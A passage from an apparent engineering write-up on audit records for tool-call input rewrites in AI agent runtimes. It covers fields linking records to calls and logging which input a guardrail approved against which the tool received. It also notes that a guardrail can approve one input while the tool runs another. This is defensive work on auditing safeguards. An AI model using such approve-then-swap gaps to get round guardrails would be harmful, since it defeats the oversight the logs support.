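`invocation_id` links the record to the tool call. `source_type` is the kind of component that made the change (a hook, a permission prompt, an adapter, a migration or the runtime itself), and `source_ref` identifies which one. The record refers to the old and new inputs without copying them, so a team can store the inputs separately and limit who can read them. This matters when a rewrite removes a password, because the old input still contains it.

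These records become more useful if the team also logs which input each guardrail approved and which one the tool received. In the example, the guardrail approved `input_1` and the tool ran with `input_2`. The team can then search for every call where the two inputs differ and `changed_fields` includes a field that the guardrail depends on. They can rerun the guardrail on the input the tool received to find which of those calls broke the rule.

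The tool itself should log the arguments it receives, because a log showing that a hook returned a new input doesn't prove that the runtime applied it. Cursor's log showed the hook's replacement text correctly, but Cursor never used that text.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that logs could replace prevention, because an attacker inside a system may be able to erase them. Even a complete log can only show afterwards that 5,000 customer records left the database.
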